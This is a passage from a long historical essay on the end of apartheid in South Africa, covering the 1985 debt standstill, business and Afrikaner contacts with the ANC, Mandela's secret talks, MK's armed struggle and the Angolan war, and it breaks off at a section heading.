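People remember Botha's speech for the line "Today we have crossed the Rubicon", an allusion to the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. The speech offered Black people no concessions and attacked foreign pressure for reform. Giliomee writes in *The Rubicon revisited* that it set off a massive outflow of capital, but the banks had begun to leave two weeks earlier. According to an account in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, rumors of Chase's decision reached the government almost at once, so Botha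 probably knew that a major lender was leaving when he chose to be defiant.

### Why the banks left

Hirsch thinks the banks acted mainly because they feared they would not be repaid. ODI argues that their reasons were not mainly financial, because South Africa's debt payments were modest compared with its exports, but the figures support Hirsch. NZPA-Reuter's *Banks squeeze South Africa*, a dispatch from late August 1985, gives a calculation that about $12 billion of bank loans had to be repaid within a year. It also reports a warning from Barclays National, South Africa's largest bank, that foreign banks were demanding more than the country's gold and currency reserves could cover. When reserves fall short like this, each lender wants to be repaid before the others, even if the country could eventually repay them all.

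The revolt frightened the lenders. Barclays National blamed the unrest for their demands for repayment. The CIA traced the near-panic sales of the rand to riots outside a prison in February, the police killings near Port Elizabeth in March, the state of emergency in July and Botha's speech in August. An American bank official told the Multinational Monitor (1986) that he did not expect the risks to ease "until the political crisis is solved".

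Investors had also moved capital out of South Africa after police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in 1960. Davis reports that foreign money paid for 24.5 percent of South African investment in 1975–76 but only 2 percent during the unrest of 1977.

American banks left first for reasons beyond the revolt itself. They could leave sooner because about 85 percent of their loans to South Africa were short-term, compared with 57 percent of British loans and 31 percent of German ones. Years of protest from students and churches had also given them less reason to wait. Chase had given up its own investment in South Africa under such pressure about fifteen years earlier, though it still lent to businesses there.

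Campaigners probably had more effect on how long foreign lenders stayed away. After Sharpeville, Chase led ten American banks in lending South Africa $40 million. The government crushed the opposition, and investors returned for a decade of rapid growth. The emergency of 1986 also suppressed street protests, but long-term lenders mostly stayed away. By then 26 major American banks had formal policies against new loans to South Africa, compared with three in 1984, and the Act of 1986 soon made most new American loans illegal. South Africa was also a worse investment than in the 1960s, with high inflation and a weak gold price, so the bans were not the only reason lenders stayed away.

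### Why a country with modest debts had to slow its economy

*South Africa*, a February 1990 report by the US General Accounting Office, explains that the loss of credit hurt so much because most of the country's debt fell due soon and hardly anyone would lend it money to repay the old loans. The debt was small for an economy of that size, and some bankers called the country "underborrowed". In December 1989 traders paid about 70 cents for each dollar of South African debt, compared with 36 cents for Mexico's and 13 for Argentina's, so they thought South Africa fairly able to pay.

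Countries usually repay old loans largely with new ones. Suppose South Africa had to repay $2 billion in a year. If banks lent it another $2 billion, it could go on importing as before. If they refused, it had to earn $2 billion more from abroad than it spent there, or use up its reserves. Ignoring the reserves, the sum is:

current account surplus = debt repayments + other money leaving − new loans and investment

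The current account is a country's earnings from exports, interest and dividends minus its payments to foreigners for imports, interest and dividends. South Africa could not quickly export much more, partly because of the boycotts, so it had to import less. The government raised interest rates and restricted credit so that factories would buy fewer foreign machines and families would spend less.

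Every recovery now ran into this limit. The economy picked up in 1987 and imports rose with it. The gold and currency reserves fell by 28 percent in the first seven months of 1988, and the Reserve Bank tightened credit again. According to Coulibaly, the current account went from an average deficit of about 2 percent of national output before 1985 to an average surplus of 2.4 percent from 1985 to 1993. That shift amounted to more than 4 percent of output a year that South Africans could otherwise have invested or consumed.

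A slower economy also created fewer jobs, which weakened Black workers. ODI cites an estimate that a boycott of a fifth of South Africa's exports in 1976 would have put 433,000 people out of work, 343,000 of them not white. Foreign lenders made white rule more expensive but probably also made strikers easier to replace, which helped the mine owners in 1987.

### Three reschedulings

South Africa and its creditors made three agreements about the frozen debt. A Swiss banker, Fritz Leutwiler, mediated the first.

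| Period | Principal to be repaid |
|---|---|
| April 1986 – June 1987 | about $500 million |
| July 1987 – June 1990 | about $1.3 billion |
| July 1990 – December 1993 | about $1.5 billion |

All three agreements let creditors charge up to one percentage point more interest. Under the 1987 agreement, a bank could also exchange its frozen loan for a ten-year "exit loan", on which South Africa would repay nothing for five years and then everything over the next five. Banks converted more than $4 billion. An exit loan ranked higher for repayment, and a bank that took one no longer had to attend the rescheduling talks, which campaigners were watching. The 1989 agreement made these loans less attractive to creditors and would still leave about $6.5 billion frozen at the end of 1993.

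These were easy terms. Archbishop Desmond Tutu and other church leaders had asked the banks not to reschedule until the government made fundamental reforms, and in Britain the Anti-Apartheid Movement's *No Debt Rescheduling* campaign asked them to refuse further loans. But the banks could do little if South Africa stopped paying altogether. They would have had to sue over each loan separately, and they could seize only property in their own countries, such as a visiting airliner. In 1986 the South African ambassador in London threatened that his government might break the first agreement if creditor countries imposed sanctions. They did, but South Africa kept paying because it hoped to borrow again one day.

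South Africa also found some lenders willing to lend quietly, especially in Switzerland and West Germany. State corporations raised about $380 million in 1987, Hirsch reports, and foreign sellers still let South Africans buy goods on credit. But GAO's *South Africa* (1990), a follow-up report from June of that year, found that these sources were small. Medium- and long-term trade credit grew by at most $1.1 billion between mid-1986 and mid-1989, while at least $6.5 billion left the country.

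### What isolation cost

Estimates of the cost vary widely because they measure different things:

- GAO added up recorded outflows and found that at least $10.8 billion had left between January 1985 and June 1989. Of this, $3.7 billion repaid banks, and the rest was other debt repayment and capital flight.
- Trust Bank, a South African bank, compared actual loans and direct investment with what would have arrived at the pre-1985 rate. It put the shortfall at nearly $14 billion between 1985 and 1990.
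- The IMF estimated that the country had missed out on $8 billion of foreign investment between 1985 and 1991, or 3 percent of its output in those years.
- A bankers' study that Davis cites put the whole cost of sanctions from 1985 to 1989 at $32 billion to $40 billion, including $11 billion of capital outflows and $4 billion of lost exports.

Coulibaly instead estimated how much the economy would have grown by extending the average growth of the eight years before 1985 to 1993. Output per worker had grown by 2.2 percent a year before 1985 but grew by 0.8 percent a year afterward, and was on average 9.5 percent below the earlier trend. Investment was 25.6 percent below its trend. He then modeled an economy like South Africa's that could not borrow abroad for eight years and had to send 2.4 percent of its output abroad each year. Investment and growth fell in the model too.

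Coulibaly's model makes it plausible that isolation did much of the damage, but 9.5 percent is probably too high. Growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and the eight years he used for comparison included the gold boom of 1979–80. He argues that political instability cannot explain the slump, because measures of country risk were higher just before the embargo than during it. But the revolt drove the lenders away, so its effects are hard to separate from those of isolation.

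Hazlett draws the opposite conclusion because growth sped up after the Western trade bans of 1986. He is probably right that the bans did little harm. But the recovery is weaker evidence about the effect of the loss of credit, which cut the recovery short in 1988.

### Did sanctions move the government?

In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), Levy concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role in ending apartheid. He argues that they did little economic damage and that too much time passed between the sanctions and the political change. He thinks their main effect was probably psychological, and that the collapse of the communist bloc does more to explain the change. Crawford and Klotz give sanctions more credit in *How Sanctions Work* (1999), a collection of studies. They and their contributors find that sanctions hurt the government directly and indirectly, and in some cases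 helped its opponents.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the banks' refusal to lend counts as a sanction. Levy's case is strong against the trade bans, which affected 7 percent of exports, but weaker against the loss of credit, which held back the whole economy. Klotz (1996) argues in *Norms and sanctions* that government measures worked within ordinary financial markets and reinforced them. That seems right, but it also means that sanctions were not solely responsible for the flight of capital, which Black South Africans had largely set off by revolting.

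The timing does not fully support either side. Financial pressure achieved very little in the short run. Botha was defiant in August 1985. In January 1986 he promised several reforms, and in March he lifted the state of emergency shortly before the last round of debt talks. Soon after the banks agreed to terms, he imposed a wider state of emergency.

De Klerk legalized the ANC in 1990, more than four years after the standstill. The agreement of October 1989 had already eased the debts falling due in 1990, which weakens the case that they forced him to act. Church groups had wanted the banks to demand $1.6 billion in a single year to keep pressure on the new president, but the banks settled for slightly less over three and a half years.

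The long wait is less of a problem if the prospect of many more years without growth was what mattered. In August 1986 de Kock remarked that foreign investors and banks had done more damage than the threatened trade sanctions were likely to do. In 1989 he warned that economic reform would be useless without political reform, and that growth would not exceed 2 percent if capital kept leaving at the same rate. This was an unusually political warning for a central banker, but de Kock did not decide whether Black people could vote. Direct admissions from those who did are scarce. Klotz notes that supporting sanctions was illegal in South Africa, so few people there would have said publicly that sanctions worked. A 1989 survey did find that whites took sanctions seriously.

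The loss of credit probably gave the government a strong reason to seek a settlement without determining when it would do so. That is a larger effect than Levy allows, but a smaller one than Gates Forum's *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024) attributes to American sanctions when it lists the unraveling of apartheid among their successes.

Foreign governments rewarded de Klerk more quickly than lenders did. Britain began lifting its sanctions almost as soon as he released Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader, in February 1990, and the United States lifted most of its own in July 1991. Bankers told GAO in 1990 that they would wait to see how stable a new government was and what economic policy it chose. According to the Reserve Bank, more capital left South Africa than entered it until 1994.

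## White business and Afrikaner insiders talk to the ANC, 1985–1989

Employers who were losing money to strikes, boycotts and the withdrawal of foreign lenders could press the government to share power or talk to the ANC themselves. Gavin Relly, chairman of the mining company Anglo American, met the ANC on 13 September 1985, less than two weeks after the debt standstill. Anglo also owned factories and newspapers. A survey that year found that Anglo and its subsidiaries controlled 54 percent of the Johannesburg stock exchange, though Anglo disputed the figure (Mitchell 2012, *Bridging the Gap*).

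### Six hours at a game lodge

Relly met the ANC at Mfuwe, a lodge in eastern Zambia that President Kenneth Kaunda lent them. The notes kept by Tony Bloom (1985), in *Meeting between ANC leaders in exile and SA business delegates, 1985*, list seven South African visitors. Bloom ran Premier Group, a food and retailing company. He and Relly came with another Anglo director, the head of a business lobby and three editors. The ANC sent its president, Oliver Tambo, its publicity chief, Thabo Mbeki, and four others.

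Some businessmen had dropped out after the plan leaked to President Botha. The Los Angeles Times' *Businessmen to Meet Rebels* had named Mike Rosholt of Barlow Rand, a large industrial group, among those expected, but he is not on Bloom's list. Harry Oppenheimer, Relly's predecessor at Anglo, also disliked the idea. Botha called the travelers traitors but let them keep their passports, which he had taken from other people for less. The travelers knew that Botha needed them to keep the economy running. Bloom thought the government could call them naive, but since they ran large businesses, "we couldn't be accused of treason".

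Relly had concluded that Black leaders would keep rejecting piecemeal reform until the government visibly negotiated about sharing power. He also wanted to find out what the ANC would do with the economy. Unlike a bank, which could stop lending to South Africa, Anglo could not move its mines elsewhere. Financial Mail's *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (2022) quotes Anglo director Michael Spicer admitting years later that the company had acted out of self-interest, though he hoped it was enlightened.

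The ANC wanted allies among whites who had real influence. Mbeki hoped for quick results and was deeply disappointed when none came.

### What would happen to the mines?

Business worried most about the clause in the Freedom Charter, the ANC's 1955 program, that promised to transfer the country's minerals, banks and "monopoly industry" to the ownership of the people. Davies, in *Nationalisation, socialisation and the freedom charter*, calls this a general statement of aspiration from a time when liberation was distant. That did little to reassure Anglo, which had already lost most of its Zambian mines to nationalization.

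At Mfuwe the businessmen argued that political progress depended on economic growth, and that capitalism would produce the most growth. Tambo replied that the state would have to take over some of the major corporations, because they represented "tremendous wealth in the midst of unspeakable poverty". He added that the ANC could accept a mixed economy, with private firms alongside state-owned ones.

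The ANC gave much the same answers later. In 1987 its delegates told a group of white visitors that the state should control the most important industries, but that it would be naive to take power at 12 and nationalize the banks and mining houses at 12.30. They wanted long consultations first, including with some business groups. In a 1989 memorandum to Botha, Nelson Mandela denied that the ANC's goal was socialism. In January 1990, after rumors that the ANC was softening, he wrote from prison that any change in its policy of nationalizing mines, banks and monopoly industries was "inconceivable", the Mail & Guardian reported.

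Owners had no promise that they would keep their property, and they got constitutional protection for it in later negotiations. But they learned that the ANC had no timetable for nationalization and had given the economy little thought, which Spicer took as a reason to keep talking.

### Afrikaners close to the government

Relly and Bloom were English-speaking businessmen, and Botha had little regard for "English" capital, so the ANC also needed to reach Afrikaners whom the National Party trusted. Pieter de Lange chaired the Broederbond, a secret society to which much of the Afrikaner elite belonged. In June 1986 he and Mbeki attended a conference in New York and talked alone for five hours at de Lange's hotel, according to *Trekking Outward* (Savage, 2014), a chronology of the ANC's meetings with people from inside South Africa. That month the Broederbond argued in a paper on Afrikaner survival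 that whites would not be safe if they kept excluding Black people from central government. Four days after the New York meeting, Botha imposed the nationwide state of emergency.

Frederik van Zyl Slabbert led the liberal opposition until early 1986, when he resigned from Parliament, which he had come to think irrelevant. In July 1987 he took 61 people, most of them Afrikaners, to Dakar, Senegal, to meet 17 members of the ANC. *Dakar Dialogue*, a report by Savage, who was one of the visitors, describes a frank argument about violence. The visitors objected to the armed struggle, and the ANC replied that it had tried other methods first. The ANC said it would consider a truce if serious negotiations were likely, but the government would have to free political prisoners and legalize banned organizations before talks could start. It accepted a bill of rights and promised to protect the Afrikaans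 language, but not privileges such as whites-only suburbs.

While the two sides were talking, a bomb planted by Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), the ANC's armed wing, went off in central Johannesburg. In *Meeting The Agents Of Satan*, du Preez remembers being surprised more by how easily the two sides could talk to each other than by what they said. Right-wing demonstrators were waiting at the airport when the main party flew home.

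### The talks in England and Switzerland

The most useful contacts began with Michael Young, who advised Consolidated Gold Fields, a British mining company with large South African interests. In June 1986 he asked Tambo what a company like his could do, and Tambo asked him to help the ANC open communication with Afrikaners close to the government. The Borthwick Institute for Archives' *Records of Michael Young* describes Young as personally opposed to apartheid, but also aware that the company needed a plan in case the system fell.

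From late 1987 the company paid for secret meetings in England, several of them at Mells Park, its estate in Somerset. Mbeki usually led for the ANC. Willie Esterhuyse, a Stellenbosch philosopher who had once taught Botha's daughter, led the Afrikaners. They discussed Mandela's release, the armed struggle, white fears of majority rule and what each side would need before official talks. In 1988, Mitchell writes, Mbeki said the ANC would halt the armed struggle if it could operate legally inside South Africa. Its earlier condition had been the end of apartheid.

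The National Intelligence Service, South Africa's civilian spy agency, had heard about Young's approach and asked Esterhuyse to report back. He agreed, and in February 1988, in the grounds of an English hotel, he told Mbeki about the arrangement. This turned a private discussion into an indirect channel to the government. How much Botha knew is less certain. *Extract* (Maharaj and Jordan 2021), from a book by two of the ANC leaders who had been at Mfuwe, quotes a memo in which Young wrote that the president was fully briefed and in favor of more talks. But Young's account of Botha's views came at least partly from Esterhuyse, and the Borthwick archivist knows of no direct evidence that Botha authorized the meetings.

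The journalist Wimpie de Klerk also joined the Afrikaner side. His brother, F. W. de Klerk, became National Party leader in February 1989, so the ANC had a link to the next president before he took office.

In September 1989 the two sides met without go-betweens. Mbeki and Jacob Zuma met two intelligence officers, Mike Louw and Maritz Spaarwater, in a hotel in Lucerne, Switzerland. Savage's chronology dates the meeting to 2 September, just before that month's white election, while Maharaj and Jordan date it to 12 September, just after. Botha had resigned in August, and de Klerk was acting president.

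### Mandela negotiates from prison

The government had meanwhile been talking to Mandela, whom it had held since 1962. In November 1985 the justice minister, Kobie Coetsee, visited him in the hospital. Afterward the prison authorities kept him apart from the other ANC prisoners, and he saw a chance to start negotiating in secret. He did not ask his colleagues' permission because he would have had to obey if they refused. Callinicos (1996) quotes him as saying he wanted to present them with a fait accompli.

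Regular meetings with a government team began in May 1988. Its leading figure was Niël Barnard, the head of the intelligence service, and by Callinicos's count Mandela met the team 47 times. According to the Mail & Guardian, it wanted him to give up:

- one person, one vote in a unitary state
- armed struggle
- sanctions and disinvestment
- the international isolation of the government
- mass protest campaigns

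Mandela would not give up any of them. Tambo, alarmed, smuggled in a message asking what he was doing, and Mandela answered that he wanted a meeting between the ANC and the government.

No businessman took part in the officials' talks with Mandela. The officials had hoped to split him from the exiled leadership, or at least to get him and the exiles to contradict each other, but by 1989 they had failed. In a memorandum to Botha, whom he met that July, Mandela insisted on majority rule but accepted that whites would want guarantees against Black domination, and said that negotiators would have to reconcile these demands.

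### Which employers still gained from coercion

White employers did not all have the same reason to want a settlement, because some of them still profited from controls on Black workers.

Manufacturers had the most to gain from ending these controls, which made them lose trained machine operators. Many also sold to Black customers, so township revolt hurt their sales as well as their production.

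Mine owners had more to lose than factory and shop owners did. Citing the historian Merle Lipton, Mitchell writes that racial rules broke down more slowly on the gold mines than anywhere else in the economy, with big changes only from the late 1970s. The mines also sold their gold abroad, out of reach of consumer boycotts. But by the mid-1980s mass unemployment had taken over much of the pass laws' role in keeping labor cheap, so mine owners could give up some of the coercion without losing cheap labor. Anglo had a further reason to move first because it also employed people in factories and shops.

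White farmers had the least reason to change. They paid the lowest wages, and the labor reforms of 1979 did not cover farm workers, so few faced a union. Machines had reduced their need for workers, and many relied on state loans and subsidies that a government elected by Black voters might cut. Many moved to the right in the 1980s.

Wood notes that English-speaking business had long shared the Afrikaner interest in influx control, in keeping Black unions illegal and in denying Black South Africans the vote. By 1985 the first two policies were failing or gone, and large manufacturers in particular had little reason to support the third except fear of what a Black government would do.

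### What white rule cost white households

Most white families felt the burden of maintaining apartheid through conscription. After two years in the army, men had to attend further camps that could total another two years, spread over more than a decade. From 1984 the army also sent conscripts into the townships, where they faced other South Africans instead of foreign troops.

The End Conscription Campaign, founded in 1983 and effectively banned by the government in August 1988, organized white opposition to conscription. The minister of defense told Parliament that 7,589 men had failed to report in January 1985, compared with 1,596 in the whole of 1984. Some of them were probably students who were entitled to defer their service, and the government then stopped publishing the figures. Open refusal could mean six years in prison, so it was rare, but it grew. Groups of 23 men in 1987, 143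 in 1988 and 771 in 1989 announced that they would not serve. The refusals embarrassed the government more than they weakened it, since tens of thousands of men served every year and the army never ran short because of those who refused.

Leaving the country was easier for those with money, a profession or a foreign passport. In 1986 almost 14,000 people emigrated, about twice as many as arrived. That was a small share of nearly five million whites, but employers were already short of skilled people.

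Isolation affected even whites who cared little about politics. South Africa had been out of the Olympics since the 1960s, and by the mid-1980s its rugby team had hardly any opponents left. By 1988 Danie Craven, the head of the Rugby Board, had decided that South Africa could return to international rugby only by dealing with the ANC, which was banned. That year he sent the businessman Louis Luyt to meet ANC officials in London and Frankfurt, and in October he led a delegation to meet them in Harare.

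### White voters move right and left

Lipton's surveys showed that by 1978 most Afrikaners accepted Black people in the same jobs as whites, but sharing political power remained contentious. In 1982 Andries Treurnicht and other National Party members of Parliament broke away over Botha's plan to give Coloured and Indian people a limited say in government, and formed the Conservative Party. It drew much of its support from farmers, white miners and lower-paid officials, who had the most to fear from competition or losing state help.

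In the white election of May 1987, the Conservative Party won just over a quarter of the vote and replaced the liberals as the official opposition. In September 1989 it won 31 percent, while the National Party fell from just over half to 48 percent and the new liberal Democratic Party took 20 percent. De Klerk added his party's votes to the Democratic Party's and claimed that about 70 percent of whites wanted reform. That overstated the support for reform, because the National Party had promised its voters protection for whites as a group and had not asked them to accept majority rule.

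The right found it easier to win votes than to make segregation profitable. In Boksburg, a town east of Johannesburg, the Conservatives won the council in 1988 and brought back whites-only parks. Black customers boycotted the shops, and white traders were soon pleading with the council to back down.

### Did business push the government or follow it?

Wood argues that revolt made white rule so costly that owners came to prefer a compromise and pressed the government to negotiate. Relly's trip fits this account well. He went while Botha was publicly refusing to talk, and Mitchell credits him with opening the way for others. Savage's incomplete chronology lists 9 meetings with the ANC in 1984, 19 in 1985 and 39 in 1989.

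But most of those meetings involved churches, students, lawyers, unions and other groups, and many of them would have gone to the ANC because of the revolt, even without Relly's example. Botha also took little notice of the businessmen. He imposed a harsher state of emergency nine months after the Mfuwe meeting. He kept his large majority at the next election, and few of his voters would have followed Anglo's lead.

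In 1984, a year before Relly's trip, a cabinet minister secretly sent an official to meet the ANC in Zambia, and the intelligence service reportedly made tentative contact in Geneva. These earlier contacts give some support to the view that business only followed the government. But they were soundings that committed the government to nothing, so Relly had no government decision to follow.

Callinicos, a Marxist, argues that the risings of 1984–1986 and the strength of Black unions drove the government to negotiate. That would explain why executives and officials began exploring talks at about the same time, though neither group took orders from the other. Neither could end the revolt, and business also had to worry about foreign lenders.

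Business leaders and the Afrikaner go-betweens helped make talking less dangerous. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, finds that the unofficial meetings got each side's supporters used to the idea of dealing with the enemy and let leaders learn what the other side would require. He also finds that both sides used the talks to try to divide and weaken each other. By September 1989 de Klerk could know that the ANC would consider suspending its armed struggle, that Mandela would not break with his colleagues, and that white executives who had met them had faced nothing worse than insults when they came home.

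## Guerrilla war, regional war and the end of the Cold War, 1961–1990

The armed struggle that the ANC was considering suspending had begun on 16 December 1961, when Umkhonto we Sizwe ("Spear of the Nation", or MK) announced its existence with a wave of bombings. ANC and Communist Party leaders had founded MK after the government banned the ANC. The first targets were government installations with nobody in them, according to *The Turn to Sabotage by the Congress Movement in South Africa*.

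MK never came close to defeating the South African army, so if it helped end white rule, it did so by other means. The army meanwhile fought a much larger war in Angola and Namibia, where its enemies had Soviet and Cuban support. That war ended for South Africa in December 1988, just over a year before F. W. de Klerk legalized the ANC.

### MK's attacks

The yearly counts come from the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report*, the findings of the official inquiry into political crimes under apartheid.

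| Period | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | about 190 |
| 1964–1975 | none of significance |
| 1976–1984 | about 265, including 44 in 1984 |
| 1985 | 136 |
| 1986 | 228 |
| 1987 | 242 |
| 1988 | 300 |
| 1989 | 216 |

The long gap began in July 1963, when police arrested key members of MK's high command at Rivonia, outside Johannesburg. They and Nelson Mandela, who was already in prison, received life sentences. MK sent men to fight alongside Rhodesian guerrillas in 1967 and 1968, but hardly any trained fighters got home. *Military Combat Work* (Simpson 2011) describes how the ANC rebuilt its underground in the early 1970s from Swaziland, Mozambique and Tanzania. The Soweto uprising of 1976 then brought the ANC a new generation of recruits.

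MK carried out its best-known attacks in the next few years. In June 1980 it set fire to Sasol's oil-from-coal plants. In 1982 it bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town. In May 1983 its car bomb outside the air force headquarters on Church Street in Pretoria killed 19 people, more than any other MK attack.

Most attacks were much smaller. Until 1984 the usual targets were installations such as railway lines and electricity transformers. Counts of attacks in 1988, the peak year, range from 249 to 300, which is less than one a day across the whole country.

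### What the attacks cost MK

Howard Barrell, a journalist who had worked in the ANC underground, wrote his doctoral thesis on its strategy. In the thesis's *Conclusion* he counts 634 guerrilla attacks between 1976 and 1986, nearly all of them by MK. For every three attacks, the police and army killed or captured slightly more than two guerrillas. They also found most of the weapons:

| Weapon, 1976–1986 | Used by guerrillas | Captured or neutralized |
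|---|---|---|
| Hand grenades | 163 | 1,549 |
| Limpet mines | 150 | 518 |
| Firearms | 82 incidents | 670 |
| Land mines | 33 | 49 |

Land mines were the most effective, probably because guerrillas laid many of them within a few kilometers of the border and never had to hide them for long.

The figures came from the police, who were not neutral. But the Truth Commission used similar police records and judged them reliable because the police had compiled them for their own use. ANC officials also described much the same failures to Barrell.

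He found that guerrillas usually survived only briefly inside the country, and that many who survived still depended on commanders abroad. An MK list that SABC published with the commission's findings names 197 combatants who died inside South Africa, most of them in combat.

MK killed few soldiers or policemen in return, and township residents were a greater danger to the police than MK was. *The Road to Vula*, another chapter of Barrell's thesis, reports that political violence killed almost 900 people in roughly the whole of 1985. Only 27 of them were members of the security forces, and guerrillas reportedly killed just one of those 27.

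### No safe border

Until the mid-1970s MK, unlike guerrillas elsewhere in southern Africa, could not cross a border to rest, train and collect weapons, because white or colonial governments ruled most of the territory around South Africa. Angola and Mozambique became independent in 1975 under governments friendly to the ANC, but the camps in Angola were far from Johannesburg. Botswana, Lesotho and Swaziland were closer but too weak to protect MK from the South African army. IDE-JETRO's *南アフリカによる越境攻撃*, a Japanese chronology of South Africa's cross-border attacks, lists 12 deaths in a raid on Matola, Mozambique, in January 1981 and 42 in a raid on Lesotho's capital in December 1982. The dead at Matola included several of the young commanders behind the Sasol attacks.

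Conditions inside South Africa were no better for guerrillas. Ronnie Kasrils, who headed MK's intelligence department, writes in *How the armed struggle succeeded* that the country had few forests to hide in and hardly any peasantry left to feed and shelter fighters. The loss of land that had pushed Africans into wage work had also removed most of the peasants rural guerrillas usually rely on. Townships were also hard to hide in because they stood apart from white areas and had few access roads. In October 1984, 7,000 soldiers helped police seal off three of them and search for suspects.

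### The Nkomati Accord

South Africa put pressure on Mozambique by backing Renamo, a rebel movement that was wrecking the country. On 16 March 1984, beside the Nkomati River, President Samora Machel signed a non-aggression pact with P. W. Botha. According to CSVR's *Accord of Nkomati*, the pact's main term barred each country from letting anyone use its territory as a "base, thoroughfare" or in any other way for attacks on its neighbor. The Christian Science Monitor's *Crossing borders* reports that South Africa kept interfering in its neighbors' affairs despite the pact.

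Mozambique did act against MK. Barrell's *Leading from behind* says that the ANC lost most of its main operational base there and that infiltration nearly stopped. The ANC had hurried some fighters across the border after the signing, and they suffered terrible losses.

The township revolt therefore began in September 1984 without much help from MK, which was attacking less often than the year before. The ANC's president, Oliver Tambo, had told members that victory would come from the efforts of people inside South Africa. Barrell calls this making a virtue of necessity. The ANC could broadcast encouragement but had no commanders in the country to direct anyone.

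From mid-1985 MK tried to catch up with the revolt by sending in more fighters, in Operation Zikomo. One organizer remembered giving each man a rifle, perhaps a dozen grenades and R1,000 or R2,000, and sending him over the border fence. That year MK lost 31 guerrillas in 136 attacks, its lowest loss rate ever, because the police had lost control of some townships and no longer had informers there. The loss rate rose again in 1986. MK's success thus depended more on the revolt than the revolt did on MK.

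The police also exploited young people's desire for weapons. In June 1985 an agent posing as an ANC man gave booby-trapped grenades to students in Duduza, east of Johannesburg. Eight died, and activists elsewhere had reason to distrust anyone who offered them arms.

### What armed struggle may have achieved anyway

Barrell thinks MK's main achievement was prestige. Its fighters' trials and funerals showed that the ANC was risking lives against a powerful state, so even its defeats won it support. Rival movements had no comparable campaign. In The Conversation's *South Africa's armed struggle*, Barrell recalls asking Kasrils, his former commander, in 1990 how an organization with such a weak underground could have so much authority. Kasrils answered, "We've dared."

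The ANC's prestige helps explain why it led the Black side in negotiations, but it explains less about why the government negotiated at all. That prestige came from more than MK. Lodge (1992), in *The African National Congress Comes Home*, describes the extraordinary following Mandela had gained and counts 40 ANC missions abroad, more than the South African government had.

MK also gave young exiles something to join. Kasrils estimates that it fully trained about 8,000 people in thirty years. Instead of fighting at home, many of them fought in Angola against UNITA, a rebel movement South Africa supported. The deployment was unpopular, and some units mutinied in 1984. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the ANC executed seven mutineers and imprisoned others.

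Kasrils adds that the attacks frightened whites and worried Western governments. In November 1985, after attacks in the Transvaal, the ANC played on white fears of worse to come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will Escalate War, S. African Guerrillas Say*. But frightened voters could also turn to the Conservative Party or support harsher policing. The attacks forced the government to guard power stations and police stations, though the army's largest expenses were in Angola and Namibia.

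MK's attacks gave the ANC something to offer in negotiations, since only the ANC could call them off. It suspended them in August 1990. The suspension let de Klerk tell white voters that talking had brought them peace, which mattered more to the government than stopping the damage MK was doing.

### The ANC's own verdicts

On 18 January 1990 Alfred Nzo, the ANC's secretary-general, mistakenly read journalists an internal paper in which the ANC admitted that it lacked the capacity "to intensify the armed struggle in any meaningful way". Two weeks earlier he had publicly suggested otherwise. Lodge found that by 1992 ANC spokesmen readily conceded that the campaign had never been more than "armed propaganda", attacks meant to inspire people rather than to weaken the enemy.

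In 1997 the African National Congress told the Truth Commission that armed struggle had been only one of its methods. Siphiwe Nyanda, perhaps MK's most effective field commander, said in 2016 that South Africans had "liberated themselves". Kasrils judges MK more favorably. He argues that it was still growing in 1990, that it had smuggled 40 tons of weapons into the country in one operation alone, and that more time would have strengthened the ANC's position. Yet he too says that MK could not have beaten the army on the battlefield and that its role was secondary to mass protest.

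Others think armed struggle did harm. *Umkhonto We Sizwe*, a critical study of the campaign, argues that the ANC turned to arms because it had failed to organize workers and the poor, and that exile moved the struggle even further from them. Barrell's evidence partly supports this. ANC strategists long treated political organizing as a way to prepare for guerrilla war, while unions and township groups grew mostly without their help. But the ANC may not have been able to organize openly in the 1960s, when the government was jailing its leaders.

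### Angola and Namibia

South Africa had ruled Namibia, the former German colony to its northwest, since the First World War. From 1966 the Namibian movement SWAPO fought for independence, and after 1975 it had bases in Angola. Angola's government relied on Soviet weapons and Cuban troops. South Africa repeatedly invaded southern Angola to attack SWAPO and help the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, which also received American aid from the mid-1980s.

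The largest battles began in 1987:

1. In August the Angolan army, with Soviet advisers, advanced southeast from the town of Cuito Cuanavale toward UNITA's territory. South African troops stopped it at the Lomba River in September and October and destroyed much of one brigade.
2. The Angolans retreated to Cuito Cuanavale. South Africa and UNITA followed, and Fidel Castro sent Cuban reinforcements.
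3. Between January and March 1988, South African and UNITA forces repeatedly attacked the defenders' positions east of the town. They pushed them back but failed to drive them across the river.
4. Cuban troops then advanced toward the Namibian border farther west and built airfields within reach of it. On 27 June their aircraft bombed South African soldiers at the Calueque dam, killing about a dozen.

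Both sides said they had won. Kasrils calls Cuito Cuanavale a defensive victory that opened the way for the Cuban advance. South African generals replied that they had never set out to capture the town, had saved UNITA, and had lost a few dozen men while the Angolans lost thousands. The South Africans clearly won the fighting of 1987, but by mid-1988 they could not go further without risking a much larger war against Cuban troops.

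South Africa had also lost control of the air. Cuban pilots flew modern Soviet fighters, while the arms embargo kept the South Africans from replacing their aging Mirages. Without air cover, their ground troops, many of them white conscripts whose parents could vote, were likely to suffer heavier losses.

American diplomats had spent years trying to link Namibia's independence to a Cuban withdrawal from Angola. South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed to both in New York on 22 December 1988. Cuba would bring home about 50,000 troops by mid-1991, and South Africa would leave Namibia after elections under UN supervision. The three countries also promised not to let anyone use their territory to attack the others.

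The ANC therefore had to leave its Angolan camps, and MK lost its main base under an agreement that followed its allies' success. Many fighters moved to Uganda, more than 2,000 kilometers from the South African border. Lodge mentions brawls among displaced guerrillas in Lusaka, the Zambian capital, where the ANC had its headquarters.

The South African government still had some fear of SWAPO before Namibia's election in November 1989. Focus (1990) reports that just before the vote, Foreign Minister Pik Botha put troops on full alert, citing intercepted UN messages about a SWAPO invasion. The UN called the messages forgeries. The election went ahead, and SWAPO won 57 percent of the vote, short of the two-thirds it needed to write a constitution alone. White South Africans then saw a movement with Soviet weapons accept a negotiated constitution in a neighboring country.

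### The Soviet retreat

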